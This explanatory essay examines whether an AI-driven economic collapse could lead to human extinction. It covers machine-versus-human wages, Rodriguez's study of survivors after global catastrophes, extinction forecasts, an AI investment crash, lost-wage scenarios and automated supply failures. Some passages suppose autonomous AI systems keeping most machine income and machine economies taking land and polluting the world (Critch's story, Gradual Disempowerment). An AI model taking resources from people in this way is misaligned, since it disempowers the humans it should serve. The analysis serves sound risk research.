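| One machine | 100 | 100 |
| One person | 1 | 10 |

The machine is better at both tasks. But packing 10 crates takes a tenth of its day, in which it could have made 10 designs. The person gives up only 1 design to pack the same 10 crates. Both sides gain if the machine's operator gives the person 6 designs a day to pack them. The machine makes 10 extra designs, so the operator keeps 4 more than before. The person receives 6 designs instead of making 1, a gain of 5.

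Now suppose that the plot that grows one person's food for a day could instead hold enough solar panels to run a machine for a fifth of the day. The plot's owner could earn 20 designs a day from the panels, so will not sell the food for less. The person's 6 designs buy less than a third of a day's food. Even if the operator handed over the entire gain of 10 designs, the person could buy only half a day's food.

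A short formula gives the general condition. Let *h* be the fraction of a machine's daily output that a person can match at the task where people compare best. Let *f* be the fraction of a machine's day that the resources behind one day's food could power. Then:

highest possible wage, in days of food = *h* / *f*

With *h* at 0.1 and *f* at 0.2, the highest possible wage is half a day's food. A person can live on wages only if *h* is at least as large as *f*. If engineers make machines ten times better at both tasks, *h* falls to 0.01 and the highest possible wage falls to a twentieth of a day's food. The person and the operator still both benefit when the person packs crates.

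The result depends on the assumption that machines are cheap and plentiful, so that land and energy are what limit their numbers. If chips or robots were scarce, extra solar panels would have nothing to run, the plot would be worth less to the machine economy and food would be cheaper. (How far real wages would fall is a matter for economic models, which disagree.)

### Trading without the machines

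People who couldn't earn a living from the machine economy might ignore it. A farmer, a tailor and a doctor can feed, clothe and treat one another however productive the robots are. On this view, the machines would at worst leave people about as well off as they were before.

The objection is sound as long as the group owns the land, water and tools it needs. But the farmer in the example can sell a day's food to an outsider for 20 designs, which may buy far more clothing than the tailor could sew. If the farmer does that, the tailor loses a customer and goes hungry. The group survives only if its landowners stay loyal to it or prefer goods and services from other people. Religious communities and extended families might manage this. A city of tenants would find it much harder, because it has almost no farmland.

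So how much food people can buy depends heavily on who owns the plot. The next table shows this for different people in the example, if they all earned the same wage of 6 designs. In the last column, machines have become ten times as productive, which raises the price of a day's food to 200 designs.

| The person also has | Days of food per day | After machines improve tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0.03 |
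| A fixed payment of 14 designs | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| One plot of land | 1.3 | 1.03 |
| A fifth of one machine's output | 1.3 | 1.03 |

A landowner is safe in both periods because rent rises with the price of food. A fixed payment is enough to live on in the first period but not in the second. A share of machine output protects people as well as owning land does, and the share could be small. If there were ten machines for every person, giving each person a fifth of one machine's output would take 2% of the total.

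Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a more general model in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. In their model, once AI can do every essential task, the scarce factor is physical capital such as computers and robots, and nearly all income goes to its owners. Taxes and benefits based on wages then achieve little, so Growiec and colleagues favour giving everyone a stake in the capital, or paying a basic income that is funded by taxes on capital income and rises with it. Without such measures, most people would start from a poor position, because wealth is already unequally distributed. They cite estimates of American inequality on the Gini scale, where 0 means that everyone has the same amount and 1 means that one person has everything: 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in listed companies.

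Their proposals assume that AI remains aligned with people. The model also allows for autonomous AI that keeps part of the income, and treats that part like profits that go to foreign owners, because neither is available to the population. If autonomous systems kept 99% of machine income, a government could tax and share out at most the remaining 1%. In an economy 1,000 times the size of today's, that 1% would still be ten times today's total income, but it might not buy much food if machines had bid up the price of land by even more.

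Voluntary trade therefore doesn't explain extinction by itself. Landowners who understood their position would not sell the last plot that fed them, however high the offer. But they could still lose it in other ways, such as through taxation. In the example, a tax of 10 designs a day on each plot would cut the landowner's income from 26 designs to 16, less than the price of a day's food. A government would be unlikely to impose such a tax while it depended on its farmers, but it would have less reason to hold back if its revenue came from machines and its police were robots. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns about this situation.

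### Self-maintaining machines and unenforceable claims

The machines would first have to maintain themselves. Robots would need to mine ore, make chips, repair power lines and build more robots, with no step that only a person could do. Until then, the people who did the remaining work could demand food for it, or stop the machines by refusing to work. If the human population collapsed before the last such job disappeared, the machines would wear out too, and the competition for land would end while some people might still be alive. Growiec and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that AI able to automate all human labour did not yet exist, though they thought it a plausible prospect.

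Extinction would also require that no group of people anywhere could enforce a claim to what it needed. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect that most groups would become weaker. Automated surveillance could stop protests before they began, and robot soldiers would not refuse orders. But one state might keep control of its army, or one group of shareholders might keep control of its companies. Critch's story rules out such exceptions by having industry ruin the air and water for everyone at once. Without such a worldwide cause, a single country that could defend a little farmland would keep the species alive, even if its share of the world economy were negligible.

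## The view that collapse would leave survivors

Rodriguez argues in detail that the survivors of a collapse would be unlikely to die out within about a generation, even if the original disaster killed 9,999 people in every 10,000. Her main reason is that the survivors would live in many separate groups, and the species would continue if just one group lasted.

She calls her study a first step. The Forethought Foundation, which funds research on humanity's long-term future, paid for it. One of her two supervisors was Lewis Dartnell, whose book *The Knowledge* explains how survivors might rebuild civilisation. She read academic papers, popular books and newspaper articles, interviewed experts and made rough calculations. She recorded how long she spent on each question, including 5 to 10 hours on whether people could live without modern food, water and power, and about one hour on whether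 natural disasters could wipe out a small population. The times she lists total 13 to 23 hours, so her estimates are best treated as informed guesses.

Rodriguez examined three cases.

| Dead at the start | Survivors | Other damage | Example | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Pandemic | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe cooling | Nuclear war | Very unlikely |
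| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary cooling | War with nuclear and biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

Readers who commented on Rodriguez's post give the numbers behind these phrases. "Very unlikely" means 1% to 10%, and the highest risk in any of the cases is 30%. Her verdict on the third case therefore leaves a lot of room for extinction. (One sentence in the post calls extinction "fairly likely" in that case. A commenter identified this as a slip, since the summary and the closing judgement both call it unlikely.)

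None of the three cases begins with an economic failure. An economic collapse caused by AI might kill few people at first and leave roads and power stations standing. Physical conditions would be most similar to those in the first case, but twice as many people would need food.

### Living on leftover supplies

In the first case, Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse. She finds it hard to believe that 4 billion people with undamaged equipment would fail to keep power and water running somewhere, and most of the experts she interviewed agreed. But Dartnell and others think collapse is likely at that death toll or a lower one.

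One commenter, more optimistic than Rodriguez, argued that if a pandemic killed half the population, the survivors would need only half the food, and could farm the better half of the land and run the better half of the power stations. Another replied that workers would probably stay at home during the pandemic, and that soldiers could not replace them all. After an economic collapse the workers would still be alive, although many might have forgotten how to do their old jobs if machines had replaced them years earlier.

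Rodriguez then supposes that every critical system does fail. For a while, people could live on what remained in shops, warehouses, pharmacies and petrol stations. This time, which she calls the grace period after Dartnell, would give people a chance to learn to farm, fish and hunt before the supplies ran out.

The length of the grace period depends on how many people share the supplies. A commenter on Rodriguez's post estimates that the world's stored food at the end of a calendar year would feed everyone for about six months. Six months of food for 8 billion people would feed 4 billion for a year, 800 million for five years or 80 million for fifty, although much of it would rot long before then. The stock would be about half as large just before the northern harvest. Rodriguez's own estimates assume that people eat the food before it spoils, and she warns that the grace period could otherwise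 be much shorter. It could also be longer, because she leaves out livestock, including the world's roughly one billion cattle.

If nobody died at first, 8 billion people would share the same food, and it would last only six months. A collapse that began with few deaths could therefore quickly lead to famine.

Rodriguez expects people to fight over supplies until few enough remain for everyone left to live on them. After that, she thinks, fighting would be more dangerous than sharing. In her worked example of the first case, the one in which she thinks extinction is least likely, 4 billion people survive the pandemic, but their number then falls to between 10 million and 100 million. At least 97.5% of those who survived the pandemic would therefore die, bringing the total death toll to more than 98% of humanity. Elsewhere in the post, she allows for hundreds of millions of survivors, or even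 a few billion.

### Farmers, explorers and survival handbooks

Most city dwellers don't know how to feed themselves without shops, and Rodriguez discusses evidence that this could kill them. She draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who describes European expeditions whose members starved or fell ill in places where local people lived well. More than 100 men on the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the Inuit did. The Burke and Wills expedition ended in disaster in Australia, where one of the few available foods was nardoo, a plant that slowly depletes the body of vitamin B1 unless people prepare it correctly.

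She answers that between 1 and 2 billion people already have the necessary skills because they live by subsistence farming, growing food mainly for their own households. If a disaster killed half of them, between 500 million and 1 billion would remain. If only a tenth of those could carry on without bought fuel, seed or fertiliser, that would still leave at least 50 million people. The one-tenth figure is a guess, but even if it were thousands of times too high, the number of farmers left would still exceed the minimum viable population.

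Other survivors would have advantages that the explorers lacked, such as written instructions for every kind of environment. Rodriguez found nearly all the knowledge that could have saved Henrich's explorers, or close substitutes for it, in the *SAS Survival Handbook*, a popular wilderness guide. She guesses that between 5% and 25% of inexperienced people would meet their needs while they learned. But using a technique while hungry is much harder than reading about it, and she says her biggest uncertainty in this case is whether she has underestimated the difficulty.

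### Survival in a colder climate

In the second case, a nuclear war destroys much of the leftover food and its smoke cools the climate. Rodriguez assumes 55% of supplies are lost, because about that share of people live in countries that have nuclear weapons or belong to nuclear alliances. By the arithmetic above, the rest would feed 800 million people for a little over two years. She expects farming to fail across most of the Northern Hemisphere but to remain possible in places such as New Zealand and Australia. The cooling would fade within about ten years.

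She also considers radioactive fallout and judges that it would be too patchy to kill everyone. The Chernobyl accident contaminated less than 60,000 square miles, mostly at nonlethal levels. Australia covers almost 3 million square miles and has one reactor.

Rodriguez estimates that between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions of people would eventually survive. The range is wide because so little is known about this case, but even its lower end is far above the minimum viable population. David Denkenberger directs ALLFED, a research group that studies how to feed people after global disasters. Rodriguez cites him as not expecting the population to fall below that minimum, but he replied under her post that he still considers the probability of extinction non-negligible.

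Another commenter thought her range of 1% to 10% was too high. The world had about 800 million people in 1750, and the yields of some major crops have risen more than 600% since then. This is only partly reassuring, because modern yields depend on fertiliser, pesticides and machinery as well as knowledge. Some people think modern crop varieties would do worse than traditional ones without those inputs.

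### The smallest group that could last

If 800,000 people survived, leftover food would spoil before they ran out of it. The greater danger is that they might be scattered in groups too small to persist.

Part of this danger is genetic. A harmful recessive gene variant causes disease only in someone who inherits it from both parents. Two carriers of the same rare variant seldom have children together in a large population, but in an isolated band of 30 people everyone soon becomes related, so more children inherit the variant from both parents.

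Small populations also lose genetic variation by chance, since some people leave no descendants. In the standard model, a population of *N* breeding adults loses 1/(2*N*) of its genetic variation in each generation. Fifty adults would lose 1% per generation, and 500 would lose 0.1%. A group that grows quickly therefore loses much less than one that stays small for centuries.

Rodriguez's range of 100 to 1,000 people comes from the economist Robin Hanson, according to a commenter. Hanson cites genetic studies suggesting that groups of about 70 people colonised Polynesia and the Americas. Rodriguez adds that 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. This population has higher rates of several inherited diseases but has grown rapidly. She concludes that falling below the minimum would make extinction more likely but not certain.

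These examples show that small founding groups can succeed, but not how often they fail, because the groups that died out left no descendants to study. Even a hundred people with healthy genes could die in one bad winter. As another commenter pointed out, biologists usually define a minimum viable population as one that can withstand natural disasters and runs of bad luck as well as inbreeding.

Survivors count toward the minimum only if they can reach one another. If 800,000 survivors lived in 80,000 bands of ten, no band could last long alone. Rodriguez calculated that, if the bands were spread evenly over the world's land, each would have to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. Groups of 100 would have to cross an area the size of the San Francisco Bay Area. She assumed that the groups wanted to meet and that no seas or mountains separated them. Rivers, roads and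 abandoned cities would draw people together, and some survivors might have radios. Fear of infection could keep them apart, but she thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of groups would avoid all the others for a generation.

She then asks whether droughts, storms and disease could kill those who remained. Natural disasters killed less than 0.2% of the world's population even in 1931, their deadliest year in the past century. She still expects such shocks to reduce a population of 800,000 to tens of thousands over the following decades.

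This is in tension with her estimate that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 initial survivors (99.999% to 99.9999% dead), because the population in her third case could fall into that range. One possible answer is that people who had survived for decades would already know how to farm, unlike the same number of people just after a disaster.

### Why many weak groups can be safer than a few strong ones

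Rodriguez tests her conclusions with a simple calculation. Let *p* be the chance that any one group dies out and *n* the number of groups. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is:

P = *p*^*n*

She applies this to the 8 million people who would be left if 99.9% died, and makes the very pessimistic assumption that each group has a 99% chance of dying out.

| People in each group | Number of groups | Chance that every group dies out |
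|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,000 | About 1 in 10^35 |
| 10,000 | 800 | About 1 in 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 45% |
| 1 million | 8 | 92% |

With 800 groups, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99^800, or about 0.03%. The chance is higher in the lower rows because they have fewer groups, but a 99% failure rate is also much harder to believe there. A group of a million would die out only if almost none of its members survived and had children, which Rodriguez finds implausible.

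The calculation also helps make sense of her estimate of the population size below which extinction becomes more likely than not. If each group has a 99% chance of failing, the chance that they all die out passes 50% when there are fewer than 69 groups. At 1,000 people per group, that is 69,000 people, which is within her range of 8,000 to 80,000. She presents the range as a judgement and does not derive it this way.

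The result is extremely sensitive to *p*. In Rodriguez's third case, 800,000 survivors might form 80 groups of 10,000. If each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction would be 45%. She thinks 90% is the highest reasonable figure for groups of that size, which would make the chance of extinction about 1 in 4,600. Nobody knows enough about life after a collapse to say whether the failure rate would be 90% or 99%, yet the resulting chances of extinction differ by a factor of about 2,000.

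### A common cause

Rodriguez warns that her calculation understates the danger if the groups' fates are linked. A common cause is a single threat that strikes every group at once. Let *c* be the probability that such a threat kills them all. If it doesn't, which has a probability of 1 − *c*, they can still die out separately. The chance of extinction is then:

P = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*^*n*

If there is a 5% chance of a common cause that kills every group, and each of 800 groups otherwise has an independent 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0003, or about 5%. The next table gives the results for other numbers of groups.

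| Number of groups | No common cause | *c* = 1% | *c* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92.3% | 92.4% | 92.7% |
| 80 | 44.8% | 45.3% | 47.5% |
| 800 | 0.03% | 1.03% | 5.03% |
| 8,000 | Practically 0 | 1.00% | 5.00% |

Having more groups makes it less likely that they all die out separately, but it can't bring the total chance of extinction below *c*. Making each group stronger can't do so either. If the 800 groups each had a 90% chance of dying out instead of 99%, the total would fall only from 5.03% to 5.00%. Evidence about farmers, food stocks and survival skills bears on how many groups there would be and how well each would cope. Someone who fears a threat that would kill every group could accept that evidence and still expect extinction.

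The groups can also share a danger that does not kill everyone directly. Suppose there are 800 groups and a 10% chance that conditions are very bad everywhere. Each group has a 99.99% chance of dying out if they are, and a 99% chance otherwise. The average risk to a group is then 99.1%. Treating the groups as independent at that average gives a chance of extinction of about 1 in 1,400. But if the bad conditions occur, the chance that all 800 groups die out is 92%, so the correct overall chance is about 9%.

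Rodriguez gives several reasons to expect the fates of surviving groups to be only weakly linked. The groups would be far apart, with little transport to carry a disease between them. Some would consist mostly of farmers, some would cooperate better than others, and some might by chance be immune to a particular infection. She also finds it very difficult to imagine a disaster that affects every region equally. Still, she accepts that a nuclear winter would affect every group to some degree, and that shock and distrust after the disaster might be universal. If all the survivors were confined to one region, such as part of Australia, a single drought or attack could kill them.

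An ordinary economic collapse seems unlikely to be a common cause, since people who grow their own food could still eat. The machine economy in Critch's story is much more likely to be one, because its factories pollute air and water everywhere. It could also take land from subsistence farmers, who, in Rodriguez's account, are the most likely to survive because of their skills. None of her three cases includes AI systems that keep operating after the collapse.

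The commenter who was more optimistic than Rodriguez about the first case also saw future wars as a potential common cause. This commenter thought most of the extinction risk from war would come from a conflict with far larger arsenals than today's, including billions of robotic drones that would hunt down survivors, even in bunkers.

Much of the dispute over extinction therefore depends on whether the machines would keep working after the human economy failed. If they stopped too, the survivors would face hunger, disease and conflict with one another, and Rodriguez's reasons for expecting some of them to live would be strong. If the machines could repair themselves and needed the same land as the survivors, being spread across thousands of separate groups would give people much less protection.

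### Extinction after the first generation

Rodriguez considers only the first generation, so her estimates leave out the dangers that most concern Michael Aird, a researcher who commented on a draft. He wrote that her analysis made him somewhat less worried about global catastrophes, but that direct extinction had never been his main concern. He worried more that a collapse might lead to further disasters, permanent stagnation or a recovered civilisation with worse values.

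Aird also found it unclear whether Rodriguez's estimates include later wars, because she excludes second catastrophes but discusses weapons of mass destruction in her second case. If they are meant to, he would be much less certain than she is. He suggested that a partial collapse might even be more dangerous than a complete one, because some groups could still use their weapons. Survivors might also regain such weapons before restoring treaties, reliable chains of command or a balance of power.

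A small continuing risk adds up over time. Suppose the survivors' descendants had a 1% chance of dying out in each century that they lacked modern technology. If they lacked it for 5,000 years, their chance of extinction would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. These numbers are only illustrative, but a low risk in the first generation can add up to a high risk in the long run. Much would depend on how soon industry returned.

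### Forecasts of catastrophe and extinction

Few forecasters have given separate probabilities for a global catastrophe and for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament that collected both between June and October 2022. The participants were experts on various threats and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range predictions. The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

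In these forecasts, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The extinction forecasts therefore include some outcomes in which at least Rodriguez's minimum viable population survives.

Dividing the forecasters' chance of extinction by their chance of catastrophe shows roughly how likely they thought a catastrophe would be to kill nearly everyone. The ratio is 30% for the experts and 11% for the superforecasters. It varies greatly with the cause, as the superforecasters' median estimates for 2100 show.

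| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |

The last column is approximate because it divides one median by another, but the superforecasters evidently thought an AI catastrophe far more likely than a nuclear war to leave almost no survivors. This would make sense if they expected AI to act as a common cause. Their figure covers every kind of AI catastrophe, including a deliberate attack on humanity, so it can't be used as the chance that an economic collapse would end in extinction.

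There are two reasons to treat these numbers cautiously. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that in a separate survey, the public gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute staff member expected the effect to be smaller among the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking about such risks. The experts were also unusual in that about 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where extinction risk is a common concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

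Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that in months of discussion between experts and superforecasters, neither group materially changed the other's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. They suggest that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later compared the forecasts with the results of 38 questions settled by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, so their short-range records give little reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction risk.

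A smaller study, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the sceptical group gave 0.12%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the tournament's forecasts of extinction, because an existential catastrophe can leave survivors. The institute's later *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey that returned to the lower threshold. It asked experts, superforecasters and the public about disasters that kill more than 10% of humanity, including those directly caused by AI. Such a disaster could still leave more than 7 billion people alive.

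## How deep an economic collapse caused by AI could be

Rodriguez's cases begin after a disaster has killed at least half of humanity, whereas an economic collapse would begin with a fall in output. The number of deaths would depend on how far output fell and which kinds of production stopped.

Economists usually measure a country's output by its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all the goods and services it produces, adjusted for inflation. The size of a fall in GDP is a poor guide to the danger, because it doesn't show which goods and services were lost. Farming makes up only one or two percent of GDP in most rich countries, so people could starve after a 2% fall if the loss was in farming. A country could lose 10% of its GDP without anyone going hungry if the losses were in advertising and office construction.

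AI could reduce economic output through a crash in AI investment, a loss of wages and customers, or a failure of automated systems. An investment crash would probably happen because AI earned too little, and a loss of wages and customers because AI did too much of people's work, so these two are unlikely to be at their worst at the same time.

### A crash in AI investment

In the autumn of 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) repeatedly warned about the AI boom, partly because AI companies finance one another. *IMF Warns That AI Bubble Could Take Down the Entire World Economy* (Landymore, 2026) gives the example of the chip maker Nvidia, which agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI and to put another $105 billion towards a data centre for it. OpenAI is one of Nvidia's biggest customers, so much of the money will return to Nvidia as payment for chips. If OpenAI's own customers paid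 less than expected, Nvidia could lose sales and the value of its investment at the same time.

The IMF reviewed 14 deals of this kind made since 2023 and found about $300 billion of investment in shares and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. The debt is more dangerous, because a company that can't repay its lenders may cause them to fail too. In November the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, described the world economy as "standing on one leg, on the AI leg" (Wilkins, 2026, *Economists Horrified by What AI Industry Has Done to Global Economy*).

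Share prices could fall even if AI succeeds. Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues (2026) explain why in *The AI boom*, a post on the European Central Bank's blog that gives their own views and not the bank's. While a technology is new, investors can protect themselves against its failure by also holding shares in other industries. Once the whole economy depends on it, that protection is gone, so they demand a higher return for the risk. A standard formula shows the effect:

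share price = next year's dividend / (required return − dividend growth)

In an invented example, a share will pay a $4 dividend next year, its dividends will grow by 3% a year, and investors require a 7% return. Its price is 4 / (0.07 − 0.03), or $100. If investors start to require 8%, the price drops to $80, although the company is doing as well as before. Dividend growth of 4% would then bring the price back to $100. Andersson and colleagues add that overconfident investors may already have pushed prices too high. They think a correction is likely, but say nobody can know when it will come.

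Andersson and colleagues also describe how the losses would spread. Households in the euro area hold about €440 billion in American technology shares, largely through funds that track a whole market, and may not realise how much of their money is in a few companies. If they withdrew their money, the funds would have to sell shares, which would lower prices and prompt more withdrawals. Andersson and colleagues don't estimate the resulting fall in output. Their worst case is a crash that coincides with trouble in other markets, because central banks and governments have less room to respond than they had after the dot-com crash.

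In a scenario from the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), disappointing profits or productivity cause a sharp fall in AI investment and then in asset prices. This would reduce world GDP by 1.1% by 2028 and American GDP by 1.8%, according to *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026).

These losses are best read as shortfalls from the IMF's main forecast, in which the world economy grows by 3.4% in 2027. If it grew at the same rate in 2028, it would be 6.9% larger after two years, and still about 5.7% larger with the loss. Petya Koeva Brooks, the IMF's deputy research director, thought that even this scenario was unlikely to reduce growth to the level of a global recession.

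The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 industrialised countries, reached a similar figure in December 2026. Common Dreams' *‘A Pretty Doom and Gloom Scenario’* reports that the OECD's downside case takes 0.7 percentage points off global growth in 2027 and 0.6 points off in 2028, which would leave output about 1.3% below the forecast. This case combines an AI crash with higher energy prices from the war with Iran, so AI accounts for only part of the loss. The OECD's chief economist, Stefano Scarpetta, stressed that it was not a prediction for the next year.

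Losses of this size amount to a slowdown. A crash would become an economic collapse only if defaults ruined so many banks that ordinary businesses could no longer borrow or pay one another. Scarpetta described how this could start, with AI companies unable to refinance their debts and defaults spreading to heavily indebted investors, private lenders and banks. The Straits Times' *OECD hikes global growth outlook despite energy shock* also reports his warning that government deficits are large, interest rates have risen and strategic reserves of oil and gas are low. These are good reasons to think the published estimates could be too small. But governments would have strong reasons to rescue the banks, and bankruptcies wouldn't destroy farms, power stations or data centres.

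### Lost wages and lost customers

*The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, an essay by the investment research firm CitriniResearch, describes an economy that suffers because AI works extremely well. The firm published it in February 2026 as an imaginary memo from June 2028 and called it a scenario, not a prediction. Bloomberg partly blamed the essay for a fall in share prices.

The scenario begins with companies replacing office workers with AI. Profits rise, and the companies spend part of the savings on more AI, which lets them dismiss more people. Those people spend less, so firms that sell to consumers lose revenue. These firms then cut costs by buying AI, and the cycle repeats. Weak sales discourage investment in an ordinary recession, but in this scenario they encourage investment in AI because it is a cheaper substitute for staff. CitriniResearch gives the example of a company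 that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has quadrupled while its total costs have fallen by $15 million.

Software firms suffer early, since a customer that lays off 15% of its staff also cancels 15% of its software licences. AI shopping assistants then compare every price and avoid card fees and commissions, which ruins businesses that relied on customers' habits or impatience. Former office workers take driving and service jobs, which pushes down wages there. One product manager goes from earning $180,000 a year to $45,000 with Uber. Their lost income reduces sales a lot because well-paid people do so much of the spending. CitriniResearch assumes that a 2% fall in white-collar employment reduces non-essential consumer spending by 3% to 4%.

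The trouble reaches the financial system in 2027. Private funds have lent heavily to software companies whose revenue is disappearing, and some of the money came from life insurance companies that now face losses. Mortgages become the next worry, because lenders had assumed that borrowers with excellent credit records would keep earning similar salaries for decades. By June 2028 American unemployment is 10.2%, share prices are 38% below their peak, and federal revenue is 12% below official projections.

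Even so, the scenario stops well short of economic collapse, and CitriniResearch writes in the memo that "repricing is not the same as collapse". It describes a recession in which productivity is surging and the goods are still being made, and gives no figure for the total fall in GDP. In the scenario, the full mortgage crisis has not yet happened. Unemployment of 10.2% would be about as high as America's rate in October 2009 and well below the almost 15% of April 2020, and electricity, water and food supplies held up both times.

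Critics argued that the loop would be much weaker than CitriniResearch supposed, because the money workers lose goes to somebody else. In the company example, wages fall by $30 million. AI suppliers receive $15 million of this, and the other $15 million becomes profit or lower prices. Suppose, using invented rates, that the workers would have spent 95% of their lost wages and the recipients spend 80% of the money. The workers then spend $28.5 million less and the recipients spend $24 million more, so total spending falls by $4.5 million. If the recipients spent only 20%, it would fall by $22.5 million. The spiral is therefore severe only if the gains go to people or companies that neither spend nor invest them.

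Falling prices would also help. When a shopping assistant avoids a commission, the customer keeps the money that the middleman loses. If someone's pay falls by 15% while prices fall by 20%, they can buy 6% more. People in debt benefit less, because a mortgage payment doesn't fall along with other prices. With the same changes in pay and prices, someone who spends 30% of their original pay on a mortgage could buy about 2% less of everything else. A worker who has lost three quarters of their salary would be much poorer at any plausible level of prices.

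Another reply is that cheap AI creates demand for new work. Starting a business would cost less, and people with more time and money might pay for services they couldn't afford before, such as a personal chef. CitriniResearch anticipated this argument. It accepts that past technologies created more jobs than they destroyed, but says that AI could do most of the new jobs too. The disagreement is about how much work people would still do better than AI, or be preferred for. The journalist Timothy Lee doubted that software would replace estate agents so completely, because buyers want a person to meet them and show them round.

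Governments and central banks could also replace the missing spending. During the Covid pandemic they handed out money while factories and shops were closed, so people had more money to spend on fewer goods. In CitriniResearch's scenario, production is growing and prices are under pressure to fall, so creating money and sending it to households would be much safer than it was then. The economist Tyler Cowen thought ordinary monetary policy would be enough. Other critics thought people would also need direct payments, and that governments could afford them. CitriniResearch replies that cheap credit can support banks and house prices but can't make a $180,000 employee competitive with an AI agent that costs $200 a month. That is true and a good argument for direct payments, but it doesn't show that total spending must keep falling.

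The critics' case is strong as economics, but it assumes that a government is able and willing to tax the winners or create money. In CitriniResearch's scenario, politicians spend 2028 arguing. The critics' case would also be weaker if the owners of AI could move their profits abroad, or if AI systems kept the income themselves. The second possibility is the machine economy discussed earlier, in which people can lose their livelihoods while output grows.

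Evidence from late 2026 suggests that AI was replacing workers more slowly than in the scenario. According to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), Georgieva called AI's effect on employment a slow-moving tsunami and said the IMF expected it to affect around 40% of jobs worldwide over time. That figure includes jobs that AI improves as well as jobs it downgrades or eliminates, so it isn't a forecast of 40% unemployment. She also said some of the impact was already visible. The OECD found in December that fewer than 10% of people used AI for work every day, and that most firms adopting it had not reorganised their work around it.

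### How better machines could make a country poorer

*Robots Are Us* (2015), a working paper by Benzell, Kotlikoff, LaGarda and Sachs, describes a slower way for successful automation to reduce output. In CitriniResearch's scenario, output falls because people buy too little. In the paper's model, people can buy everything the economy produces, but they save too little to replace its capital (machines, buildings and equipment).

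In the model, people work and save part of their wages when young, then live on those savings when old. Each generation's savings fund the capital that the next generation works with. Some of the young write software. When that software lasts longer, employers need less new code from later programmers and pay less for it. Output rises at first because the economy has both the old code and the existing capital. But the young earn less and save less, so the next generation has less capital to work with.

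In some of the simulations, national income rises at first and later falls below its starting point. In a simplified example with invented numbers, an economy produces 100 and pays 60 of it in wages. The young save a third of their wages, or 20, and those savings become the next generation's capital. Better software then raises output to 108 but reduces wages to 45, so the young save only 15. The next generation has 25% less capital, which in this example reduces output by about 12%, to roughly 95.

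| Generation | Output | Wages | Savings passed on as capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| First with the software | 108 | 45 | 15 |
| Second | 95 | 40 | 13 |
| Third | 90 | 37 | 12 |
| Long run | 85 | 36 | 12 |

The first generation's old people receive 63 from their capital and software instead of 40. A tax could transfer 15 of that to the young, who would then have 60 again, save 20 and leave the next generation as much capital as before. Output would stay at 108. Benzell and colleagues likewise found that carefully designed redistribution between generations and groups of workers could prevent the decline.

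The result depends heavily on who saves. In the model, only the young save, and only from wages. In practice, companies reinvest profits and rich people save much of their income from capital. If they saved enough, the stock of machines would grow even as wages fell, as it does in Critch's production web. People without property might still become poor, but total output would rise. *Robots Are Us* is therefore better evidence that automation can harm later generations of workers than that it will shrink the whole economy. A lasting loss of this kind would be worse than a recession of the same size, but a society that became somewhat poorer over several generations could still run its power grid and farms.

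### When automated systems fail

Production can also stop because the software that runs it has failed, even when people have plenty of money. Imagine a supermarket chain that uses AI to predict sales, order food, plan lorry routes and pay suppliers. At first, experienced employees check the results and could do the work themselves. After a few years, the chain has dismissed most of them, and its suppliers have automated too. If a service they all use fails, the food is still in the warehouses, but nobody knows which shop needs it or has the authority to send it.

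How soon the shelves would empty depends on the stock and on how much work people can still do by hand. Let *B* be the number of days the stock would last with no deliveries, and *m* the share of normal deliveries that staff can manage without the system. If customers keep buying at the usual rate, then:

days until the shelves are empty = *B* / (1 − *m*)

With five days of stock, the results are:

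| Share of deliveries staff can manage by hand | Days until the shelves are empty |
|---|---|
| 90% | 50 |
| 50% | 10 |
| 10% | 5.6 |
| None | 5 |

An outage does little harm to shoppers if it ends before stock runs out. Automation can shorten the time before that happens in two ways: companies lose the people who could do the work by hand, and accurate forecasts let them hold less stock. A chain with five days of stock that could do half its normal work by hand would have ten days to fix the problem. If it cut its stock to two days and could no longer do any of the work by hand, it would have only two. Panic buying would shorten that further.

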